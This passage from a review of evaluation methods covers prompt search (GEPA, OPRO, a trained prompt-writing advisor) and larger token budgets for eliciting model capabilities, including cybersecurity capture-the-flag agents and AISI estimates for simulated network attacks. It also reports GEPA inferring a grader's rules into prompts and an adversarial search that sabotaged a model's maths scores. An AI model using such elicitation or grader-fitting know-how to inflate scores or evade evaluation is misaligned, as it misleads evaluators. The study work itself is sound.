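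Failed questions may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tried adding them to OPRO and got similar results, and they concluded that the proposer couldn't work out the cause of the errors from them alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, provide much more text. Their proposer reads the model's reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools returned. It also reads any messages from the verifier, such as the errors that a compiler reports before a program gets a score of zero. The method has six steps:

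1. Divide the development tasks into a feedback set, for revising prompts, and a selection set, for comparing them. Score the starting prompt on the whole selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool.
3. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set, and save the text of the attempts and the verifier's messages.
4. Give all this to the proposer, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
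5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it does no better, discard it. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps GEPA's prompts varied. For each task in the selection set, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score. It drops any prompt if another scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. It then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that have the top score on more tasks. In the email example, prompts 1 and 4 would drop out after the first round, because prompt 2 solves every task they solve and more. GEPA would then pick prompt 2 with probability 5/8 and prompt 3 with probability 3/8.

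Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two others on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's rule, by 6.1 points when they always revised the top-scoring prompt, and by 5.1 points when they worked from the top four. In one run they illustrate, the search that always revised the top-scoring prompt found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget on failed revisions of the same prompt.

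GEPA can produce long prompts. In a program that answers questions by searching for documents twice, one starting prompt was a one-line request for the second search query. The final version included an explanation of what the first search usually misses, a warning against simply rewording the question, and examples. Advice like this seems to carry over between models better than the short phrases that OPRO found. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

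That 12.2-point gain brought GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks to 65.2%, compared with 58.7% with MIPROv2. Aali and colleagues got mixed results when they ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. GEPA scored higher than MIPROv2 on three of their six models and lower on the other three, trailing by more than 13 points on the smallest model.

Retraining does not always improve a model's performance more than a prompt search does, at least with the amounts of training Agrawal and colleagues used. They trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on the same six benchmarks, using 24,000 attempts per benchmark. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts and scored higher on five of the six. On the sixth, a set of competition mathematics problems, training reached 38% and GEPA 32%.

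The text that the proposer reads can also bring outside knowledge into the prompt. In a trial on writing code for a specialised AMD chip, Agrawal and colleagues used error messages to look up passages in technical manuals, and gave those passages to the proposer. A measure of how well the code used the chip rose from about 4% to 31%. Some of that gain probably came from the manuals, so an evaluator should describe the result as what the model can do with the manuals available.

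### Training a model to write prompts

The proposers in these methods have no special training in writing prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a proposer, which they call an advisor, starting from Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model. The model under test was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort.

The advisor reads ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b, each with the question, the response and whether it was correct. It then writes one prompt for all questions of that kind. During training, gpt-oss-20b answered the same ten questions with the new prompt, and the advisor's reward was the share of correct answers. This made the advisor more likely to write prompts that earned higher rewards. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate advisor for each of three benchmarks, using 12,800 prompts for each. They first removed training questions on which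 good prompts did no better than bad ones, because an advisor can't learn from them. This removed up to half of the questions on some benchmarks.

The table gives gpt-oss-20b's scores on new questions, averaged over ten prompts from each writer. Enigmata has puzzles, BBEH has problems that need several steps of reasoning, and PlanBench has planning tasks with stacks of blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are much larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

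| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| The advisor before training | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| The trained advisor | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

Singhal and colleagues also ran GEPA and TextGrad, another method that revises prompts using written criticism, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the proposer. Both scored below the trained advisor on Enigmata and BBEH but above it on PlanBench, where GEPA scored 50.8% and TextGrad 51.5%.

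Part of these gains may have come from making the model think for longer. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better at higher reasoning effort. One of the advisor's prompts instructs the model not to guess, to write out every step, and to check the answer before finishing. A plain prompt at a higher effort setting might have achieved some of the same improvement.

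The advisor's prompts were less reliable on other models. On Enigmata, they raised the average score by 12.3 points for the larger gpt-oss-120b and by 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano, but lowered it by 1.7 to 3.4 points for GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B. The best of the ten prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points, although choosing it after seeing the test scores overstates the gain.

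Singhal and colleagues then tested whether a second round would help. Each prompt writer revised its own ten prompts after seeing new attempts made with them. Almost all gained less than 3 points on every benchmark. The exception was the untrained advisor, which improved its weak PlanBench prompts by about 9 points.

Revising another writer's prompts could help more than revising one's own. When every writer revised the untrained advisor's Enigmata prompts, the trained advisor gained 9.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.8 and Claude Opus 5 gained 2.0. A writer may have little to add to its own prompt because it has already used its best ideas. This explanation fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that extra rounds soon stop helping. But Singhal and colleagues tested only one revision of each prompt and kept every result, good or bad. GEPA makes many revisions and discards those that fail, so the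 finding by Singhal and colleagues doesn't show that a longer search would stop improving prompts.

### How many tasks to use and when to stop

An evaluator with a fixed budget can try many prompts on a few tasks each, or a few prompts on many tasks. If a prompt's true success rate is *s*, its score on *n* independent tasks will typically be off by about

√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

Prompt 2 in the email example solved 5 of 8 emails, so the typical error in its score is about 17 percentage points. Its lead of one email over prompt 4 could easily be chance. With 100 emails, the typical error would be about 5 points.

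Zhou and colleagues save attempts by testing every instruction on a small set of tasks and testing further only those that do well. GEPA's small batch also saves attempts. Yang and colleagues instead test every GSM8K instruction on the same 260 or so training questions, so no instruction gains from an easier set.

A validation set that is too small can lead the search to a bad prompt. Aali and colleagues had only 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, so a prompt's validation score had a typical error of about 8 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, MIPROv2 chose a prompt that scored 56.5% on the test set, while the fixed comparison prompt scored 64.7%. Chance may not be the only cause, but anyone who assumed that the searched prompt was at least as good as the fixed one would have underestimated the model. Running the fixed prompt on the test set as well guards against this.

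Most searches stop when they have used up their budget. OPRO can also stop when the proposer no longer produces anything better, but that point is hard to recognize. In the GSM8K run, the search reached 78.2% at step 6. It found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", with 80.2%, at step 107, after about 800 more instructions. An evaluator who stopped at step 20 would have lost only 2 points, but could not have known that at the time.

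When scores stop rising, the cause may be the proposer or the information it gets rather than a limit of the model under test. For example, rewording the best instructions may stop helping after three rounds, while a proposer that reads the failed attempts could still find improvements. A plateau is therefore stronger evidence of a limit if searches with different proposers and different kinds of feedback all end at about the same score.

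### Estimating the spread without testing everything

Polo and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of scores across prompts, which requires results for many existing prompts but no search for new ones. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 templates on all of them would take 1.4 million attempts. Their method, PromptEval, can estimate the spread from about 28,000 attempts, the same number as two ordinary runs with one prompt.

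Each new attempt uses a template and a question that have had the fewest attempts so far. MMLU covers 57 subjects with about 250 questions each, and Polo and colleagues analyse each subject separately. With a budget of two runs, each template gets about five questions per subject, and each question appears in about two templates.

PromptEval then fits the formula given earlier, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how well the template works and how difficult the question is. It can also use features of the templates, such as line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of the text, so that results for one template help to predict results for similar ones. The estimated score of template *i* is

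*Ŝ_i* = *λ_i* × (share correct on the questions tried) + (1 − *λ_i*) × (average predicted chance of success on the rest)

where *λ_i* is the share of questions that the template has been tried on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a template gets 4 of its 5 questions right, and that the average prediction for the other 245 is 60%. Then *λ_i* is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 60%, or 60.4%. This is more sensible than concluding from five questions that the template scores 80%. But nearly all of the estimate comes from the predictions, so it is only as good as the formula behind them.

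Polo and colleagues compared the estimates with full results for 15 open models. For the median template, 200 attempts per subject were often enough. The best and worst templates needed more, and overall they report that an accurate estimate takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary runs. The method is therefore less precise for the best templates than for the median, which matters most when looking for a model's best performance.

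In the full results, the choice of template made little difference to a model's score over the whole of MMLU, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart for most models. The templates that worked best also varied from model to model.

PromptEval can help pick the best template from a fixed pool by dropping the least promising ones in stages. Polo and colleagues did not study the case where a proposer keeps adding new prompts, which they leave to future work. Such a search can find prompts that score far above or below any in an existing pool. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini do worse on 30 competition mathematics problems without changing the task. The model's score fell from 76% to 10% with a prompt that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most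 responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the low score is poor evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

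## How much better prompts raise measured scores

The gain from a prompt search depends on which plain prompt the evaluator uses as the baseline. Searched prompts often beat a bare question by several percentage points, and sometimes by far more. On exam-style questions, their lead over a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step is much smaller. A search can still raise scores a lot when the original prompt leaves out information the model needs, such as the format of the answer.

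### Step-by-step prompting

Two papers from 2022 did much to convince researchers that plain prompts understate what models can do. As *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recounts, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models worked examples that included the reasoning as well as the answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The models then did substantially better on arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbolic puzzles. Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary, because a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" could also make a model write out its reasoning.

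This probably works because a model that writes down its steps can use each one in the next, whereas a model that answers immediately has no room for intermediate results.

The effect also appears in later models. Khan gave the same 100 GSM8K problems to two OpenAI models that had no special training in reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's score from 86% to 91% and GPT-4o's from 88% to 93%.

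Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. These models get most of the benefit of step-by-step prompting from a bare question, so searching for better prompts has less room to raise their scores.

### One instruction accounts for most of the average gain

Aali and colleagues compared prompts found by search with plain prompts, both with and without a request for reasoning. They tested six models, only one of which was a reasoning model (OpenAI's o3 Mini), on three general and four medical benchmarks. The baseline prompt came from HELM, a public benchmarking framework, and didn't ask for reasoning. The alternatives were the same instruction in a different layout, that layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts from the optimizers BFRS and MIPROv2.

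Accuracy was about 6 points higher with the best prompt for each model than with the baseline prompt. Nearly all of that gain came from asking the models to reason step by step. The average score was 60.5% with the baseline, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimizers. The optimizers' prompts added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

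Search made more difference in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 62.2% with the baseline, 67.6% with step-by-step reasoning, 71.1% with BFRS and 73.2% with GEPA. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the small model Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. But on GPQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 52.5% with step-by-step reasoning to 47.8% with MIPROv2. Each GPQA score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and Aali and colleagues ran each optimizer only once, so a single difference of this size is weak evidence either way.

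Asking for reasoning also made the rest of the prompt matter less. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model has to calculate medical values from patient notes, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% with three prompts that didn't ask for reasoning and 21.7% with three that did. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0.

These results may understate what a better prompt can do. Aali and colleagues limited answers to fewer than 200 tokens, which left the model little room to reason about a hard problem. A prompt that led it to check its work or try a second approach therefore had little chance to help.

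### Why some searches gain much more

GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12.2 points from GEPA in the trials by Agrawal and colleagues, far more than the optimizers' 0.1-point lead over step-by-step prompting. This is probably because GEPA started from a prompt that left out more of what the model needed. That prompt was a one-line request for a search query, whereas an exam question usually contains most of the necessary information.

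In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found large gains from instructions about format. They tested five unnamed non-reasoning models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five business tasks from the software company SAP. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the proposer, to rewrite the instructions. One model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In one example from that task, the model had returned "null" instead of data, and the new prompt corrected this.

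Some of the other gains came from answers that the verifier had parsed incorrectly. In one GSM8K problem, a model correctly calculated that 91 trees were left and ended with "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years". The verifier took the last number, 10, as the answer and marked it wrong. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, and the same calculation then counted as correct. That model's GSM8K score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. It's unclear how much of this increase came from formatting, but the evaluators could have removed that part by fixing the verifier instead of the prompt.

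Score gains from better formatting matter to a company whose software needs answers in a fixed format. They also correct the original score, which was too low because it counted right answers as failures. But they don't show that a better prompt helped the model reason, and they would matter little in a search for dangerous abilities if a person were reading the answers.

A prompt can also raise scores by explaining how to do the task. In *PRIME* (2026), a structured prompt raised accuracy on algorithmic problems from 37.4% to 90.0% across all the models tested. The smaller models improved most, possibly because the prompt gave them reasoning steps that larger models had already learned in training. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four models on two benchmarks, where longer prompts and prompts that explained how to approach the task tended to work best. Its optimized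 prompts could beat prompts the researchers wrote using current best practice. An evaluator who finds such a gain has to decide whether the prompt brought out an ability or supplied it, a distinction Greenblatt and colleagues draw with their dictionary example.

Prompt optimization sometimes lowered scores. In the trials by Sadjoli and colleagues, TextGrad reduced one model's score on a question-answering task from 68.2% to 64.9%. Optimizing worked examples along with the instructions caused larger drops. One model fell from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K, and another from 97.4% to 85.4% on OpenbookQA, a set of simple science questions. On MMLU, one model answered all the worked examples in the prompt as well as the real question, because the new instructions no longer identified them as examples. The verifier checked only the first answer, so it marked most responses wrong.

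### Effects on rankings

Even a small gain can change a ranking if one model gains more than another. Aali and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes were between models that were already close. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the baseline prompt and trailed it by 2.2 points with the best prompts. Across all seven benchmarks, o3 Mini had the best average rank with both the baseline and the best prompts.

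A larger change on MedCalc-Bench shows how a shared prompt can favour one model. With the baseline prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. With a request for step-by-step reasoning, Claude reached 35.3%, while o3 Mini stayed at 34.2%. o3 Mini was probably already reasoning under the baseline prompt, while Claude wasn't.

Sadjoli and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the agreement between rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of models that keep the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five models make ten pairs, so if seven pairs keep their order and three swap, tau is 0.4.

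The average tau between the rankings before and after TextGrad was 0.23, which means that roughly four in ten pairs swapped order. Tau ranged from 0.95 for sorting user requests to −0.40 for answering customers' questions about products. When Sadjoli and colleagues also optimized the examples on the three public benchmarks, the average was 0.36.

These numbers probably overstate how much the choice of prompt matters. Tau counts a swap between nearly equal models as heavily as any other. On OpenbookQA, four of the five models started between 95.0% and 97.4%, so chance alone could reorder them. The test set for the customer questions had only 74 examples. For a task on database queries, the researchers tested on all 56 available examples, including those the optimizer had used. They also ran each optimization only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

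Still, a company that chose a model from the default scores would sometimes have chosen the wrong one. On GSM8K, the model that scored highest after TextGrad had been nearly 4 points behind the leader with the default prompts.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, looked at how far someone could push a ranking by choosing prompts. They tested six small embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. These models take a short instruction along with the text. The researchers tried about 40 sensible instructions for each of 11 datasets, and compared three ways of choosing among them:

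- *Default instructions for every model.* The smallest model, bge-small, came last.
- *The best instructions for one model and the default for the rest.* Some models moved up. For example, bge-large rose from fifth to third.
- *The best instructions for one model and the worst for the rest.* Any of the six models could come first, including bge-small.

The last case requires one person to choose every model's instructions, so it applies more to a dishonest comparison by a single author than to a public leaderboard. The second case is more realistic, because developers can submit their own instructions to the leaderboard. Most models' published scores were above the median score across the instructions that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried. This may be because developers reported results from whichever instruction worked best for them, without meaning to mislead anyone.

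The size of these effects may not carry over to chat models. The embedding models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and they don't write out an answer, so they can't compensate for an awkward instruction by reasoning about it.

### Prompts that suit one model and not another

Khan's study suggests that evaluators may need to search for a new best prompt when a stronger model replaces a weaker one. The table compares Khan's results with those of Aali and colleagues. In the last column, the first three rows give the average for BFRS and MIPROv2, and the other two give the result for Khan's handwritten rules against using outside common sense.

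| Test | No request for reasoning | Step by step | More elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, seven benchmarks (Aali and colleagues) | 60.5% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, same benchmarks | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| o3 Mini, same benchmarks | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, 100 GSM8K problems (Khan) | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 GSM8K problems (Khan) | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

GPT-5 scored 94.0% both with Khan's rules and with a bare question. It scored higher only when simply asked to reason step by step. In one problem, Sarah sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under Khan's rule against using common sense, GPT-5 answered that it couldn't determine the result because the phrase might refer to Monday's total takings.

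The two studies don't really conflict. Khan wrote the rules to prevent mistakes that earlier models made, and used them unchanged on GPT-5. A search on GPT-5 that included the step-by-step prompt among its candidates would probably have dropped the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a new search would find.

Step-by-step prompting still helped GPT-5 in Khan's tests. It raised the score by 2.4 points, compared with 5 on GPT-4o, but GPT-5 had fewer errors left to correct. Step-by-step prompting removed 36% of GPT-4o mini's errors, 42% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's. The elaborate prompt, with its handwritten rules, removed 50%, 75% and none. By this measure, only the elaborate prompt lost its value. Khan's label for the GPT-5 model is doubtful, so it is hard to know which later models this applies to.

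*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal on a harder task. In the college admission problem, students rank colleges, colleges rank students, and each college has a limited number of places. The model has to find the stable assignment that is best for the students. An assignment is stable if no student and college would both prefer each other to what they have. A standard algorithm, deferred acceptance, solves the problem exactly.

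Fauchard and colleagues tried eight prompts on 369 versions of the problem, each with 5 to 20 students. They used four models without special training in reasoning, which they call base models, and two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and gpt-oss-120b. The base models did best with worked examples or with the algorithm written as pseudocode (an outline of a program). The reasoning models did worst with those prompts and best with a simple request to think step by step or a description of the algorithm in ordinary English.

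Fauchard and colleagues suggest that reasoning models benefit from less detailed prompts. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the English description and the pseudocode gave the model the same algorithm. The form of the instructions may have mattered as well as the amount of detail.

For a base model, scores under two prompts could differ by up to 40%. The choice of prompt affected the reasoning models less overall, although the differences grew on harder versions of the problem. Even with the best prompts, the base models scored lower than the reasoning models did with a minimal prompt.

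Earlier research also found that good prompts often fail to transfer between models. Vera Zúñiga (2026) collects several such results in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*. In a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, the same order of worked examples gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. When they ranked different orders on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and on one with 175 billion, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.05, so knowing the best order for one model was almost no help in predicting the best order for the other. Voronov and colleagues found in 2024 that the best templates didn't transfer reliably even between models of the same family. GEPA's detailed prompts are an exception, since they carried over well from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini.

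Whether an addition helps also depends on the task. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed about 20,000 prompt revisions made by three optimizers for five models, including GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On tasks that require many small steps in order, the change in accuracy from one version of a prompt to the next was about 6 points higher for revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning than for other revisions. The change was about 6 points lower for revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material than for those that didn't.

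Gong and Wen tested 60 combinations of revision type and task type, and only these two remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The optimizers chose when to make each revision, so the revisions may not have caused the changes in scores. On mathematics, most kinds of addition were associated with lower scores, but the models were already getting 97% of those problems right, so scores could fall much further than they could rise.

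### Evidence from newer models

Most of these studies used models that developers had already replaced by late 2026, and several included no reasoning models. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested newer models and found little benefit from search in most cases. They tried several kinds of search with qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen series, on financial analysis, extracting information from contracts, and mathematics. A search that started from the plain prompt left all three scores almost unchanged, at about 0.67, 0.98 and 0.84 out of 1. GEPA raised the financial analysis score by only 0.002.

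They got similar results on harder questions. On 190 questions from GPQA, five approaches, including search, scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. GEPA tried to revise the prompt 28 times there and accepted none of the revisions. On 30 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, every approach got two or three right, so the lack of improvement there wasn't due to a shortage of errors to correct.

Yang and Li conclude that better prompts can fix misunderstandings about format and instructions, but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for a token limit that is too low. It is easy to check whether the token limit is the problem by raising it. Missing knowledge is harder to establish, because the evidence for it is mainly that the searches for better prompts failed.

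Yang and Li found only one large gain, with the strongest model they tested. On the financial task, GEPA raised the score of this model, listed as gpt-6, from 0.70 to 0.89. They report the gain as 0.14, although the two scores differ by 0.19. They attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 to GEPA working out the grader's rules from its feedback and writing them into the prompt, and the rest to better task instructions. If they are right, a prompt found by search can still noticeably improve a strong model's score, even when simpler searches on the same task find no improvement.

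The evidence is too thin to establish how much better prompts help the newest models. The financial, contract and mathematics tasks had only 20 test examples each. Yang and Li also had to discard some of their gpt-6 results because the service they used to access the model had switched to another model during an outage without telling them. They tested tasks with short answers, while evaluators looking for dangerous abilities often use tasks that take many steps and tool calls. Those tasks need more explanation in the prompt, so the small gains on exam questions may not predict how much a prompt search would raise scores on them.

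## Rewriting the prompt compared with asking again

Rewriting a prompt also gives the model extra attempts, so to measure what the rewriting itself adds, an evaluator has to compare it with other uses of the same computing power, such as running the original prompt again or letting each attempt run longer. Wei and colleagues made this comparison in May 2025 with a cybersecurity agent. They concluded that rewriting worked best, but in their results it did only slightly better than repeating the original prompt. Longer attempts can help newer models a lot, but they helped the model in that experiment much less.

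### An experiment with 36 puzzles

Wei and colleagues used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a cybersecurity competition for high-school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The researchers removed ten puzzles that the agent could not have solved, for example because a file was missing or a server had closed. They split the other 90 puzzles into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of easy and hard puzzles in each set.

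The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024. In each round, the model wrote a response, usually with a command to run, and received the result. An attempt ended after 20 rounds by default. Each way of improving the agent had a budget of 8 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia H100 chip for eight hours, which was estimated to cost under $36.

The rewriting method works on one task at a time:

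1. The agent attempts the task with the ordinary prompt.
2. If it fails, the same model reads the record of that attempt, the reason it ended, and any advice the model wrote after earlier failures.
3. The model writes new advice, with one thing to stop doing and one to three things to try. Its instructions are to keep whatever was useful in the old advice.
4. The software adds the advice to the end of the original task description, and the agent starts again from the beginning.

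No person or stronger model gives any hints. The attempts depend on each other, so the usual pass@k formula doesn't apply. Wei and colleagues count the tasks solved by the *k*-th attempt. The percentages below follow from the average numbers of unsolved tasks they report.

| Attempts per task | Solved with rewritten prompts | Solved with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 68.0% |
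| 5 | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 80.6% |

After ten attempts, an average of 6.70 tasks remained unsolved with rewriting and 6.99 with repetition. Rewriting's largest lead, after five attempts, was less than one task. The two methods are identical on the first attempt, because there is no failure to learn from yet, but their scores on it differ by about 3 points. Every later gap is smaller than that, so chance could explain all of them. Rewriting started lower and then overtook repetition, but if the lower start was only bad luck, it left some fairly easy tasks for the second attempt, and the score would have caught up anyway.

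Wei and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals around their scores, which they calculate by resampling the attempts at the same 36 tasks. The intervals show how much the scores might change if someone reran those tasks, but not if someone used different ones. With 36 tasks and a score of about 80%, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a typical error of about 7 points. The error in the gap between the two methods' scores should be smaller, because both methods used the same tasks.

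The table compares equal numbers of attempts, but attempts with rewriting use more compute. The 8 GPU-hours allowed up to 33 ordinary attempts per task but at most 15 with rewriting, so ten attempts with rewriting used about as much compute as 22 without it. At the tenth attempt, repeating the same prompt was still adding about 0.3 solved tasks per attempt. At that rate, an eleventh attempt would match ten rounds of rewriting. In their own comparison at equal compute, Wei and colleagues still ranked rewriting first, at more than 40% above a baseline success rate of 58%, but ten attempts with the same prompt already gave a 39% increase.

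The types of failure also show little advantage for rewriting. Wei and colleagues credit rewriting with reducing the number of tasks that failed because of badly formatted output from 2.9 to 0.2. But repetition reduced it from 2.4 to 0.1, so most of those mistakes went away without any advice. Rewriting was slightly better at stopping the agent from getting stuck on one command. After ten attempts, this problem still accounted for 0.6 unsolved tasks with rewriting and 0.8 with repetition.

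### Longer attempts, retraining and new agent software

Wei and colleagues also tried three ways to make a single attempt more likely to succeed. They let the agent work for more rounds, and they fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development tasks. They also had the model rewrite the agent's workflow, the code that controls how the agent plans and uses its tools, and kept the versions that did best on the development tasks.

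| Version of the agent | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 48% |
| 20 rounds (default) | 55% |
| 30 rounds | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes through the data | 53% |
| Workflow rewritten, 2 revisions | 63% |
| Workflow rewritten, 9 revisions | 63% |

Additional rounds stopped helping at about 40. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating the same output at round 5 and continued until it reached the limit.

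The evidence on fine-tuning is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report that the model fine-tuned for five passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but it did slightly worse by their failure counts, which the table uses. Training for ten passes made the model's attempts less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

Rewriting the workflow gave the best single-attempt score, but each revision took about 2 GPU-hours. After either fine-tuning or workflow changes, the 8-hour budget allowed at most three attempts per task. Ten attempts with the original agent solved far more than one attempt with any improved version, so repeated attempts were the better use of a small budget when the agent could start again.

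### When an agent can start again

Both repetition and rewriting require tasks that the evaluator can reset. An agent analysing a file can work on a fresh copy after each failure. But if a login page locks the account after several wrong passwords, the agent faces a different and harder problem on its next attempt. Wei and colleagues therefore count only one attempt for tasks that can't be reset. The agent can still benefit from more rounds within that attempt, or from improvements made beforehand. A score from ten fresh starts would exaggerate what the model could do on these tasks.

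Both methods also need a reliable verifier. Checking a flag shows immediately whether the agent has succeeded, and therefore when to stop searching and which attempt to keep. Many other tasks have no such check, and a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers is more likely to accept one as attempts accumulate.

The results may not carry over to other models or tasks. Wei and colleagues tested rewriting only on InterCode CTF. On two harder sets of puzzles, the same agent, with 20 rounds, solved about 6% of tasks (Cybench) and 3% (NYU CTF) in one attempt. Rewriting might have helped more on these sets, because repetition would leave more tasks unsolved, or less, because the model lacked the knowledge to write useful advice.

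The model also had to write its own advice. A stronger model might diagnose a failure better, but it might also notice and correct the mistake during the attempt, and so have less need for a new prompt. This would make longer attempts more valuable, and AISI's tests of newer models provide some evidence for that.

### What larger token budgets add

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Each used its own private tasks. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. When the text became too long for the model to read at once, the software shortened the record of earlier work so the agent could continue.

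Each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models released in November 2025 made better use of large budgets than older models did. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that the pattern might not hold outside cybersecurity.

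McFadyen and colleagues extended this work in June to software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They tested three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same agent software and prompts for all. Each model made ten attempts at each task. The agent could submit an answer, continue working and submit again, up to a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. In half the attempts, the software reported whether each submission was correct or, for medical questions, how many points it had earned. In the other half, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

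In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line. McFadyen and colleagues give gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 points for the same two benchmarks, but they measured from the largest budgets in common use, which they estimate at 16 million and 7.3 million tokens. At those budgets the models had already made most of the improvement, which an evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed.

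Larger budgets barely raised scores on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and the agent had no tools for checking its medical answers. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the grader or the agent software may have held the scores down.

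The largest effect was on AISI's estimate of how long a cybersecurity task a model can handle. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best recent models, AISI estimates that the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimates come from curves fitted to the results, so the exact hours are uncertain.

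The change is large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, across separate attempts. One long attempt gives the model time to explore and fix mistakes, while separate attempts give it a chance to avoid an early mistake by starting again.

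McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the largest budget, averaged over the six models. The last column gives the total budget above which ten attempts did better.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens where ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
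| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
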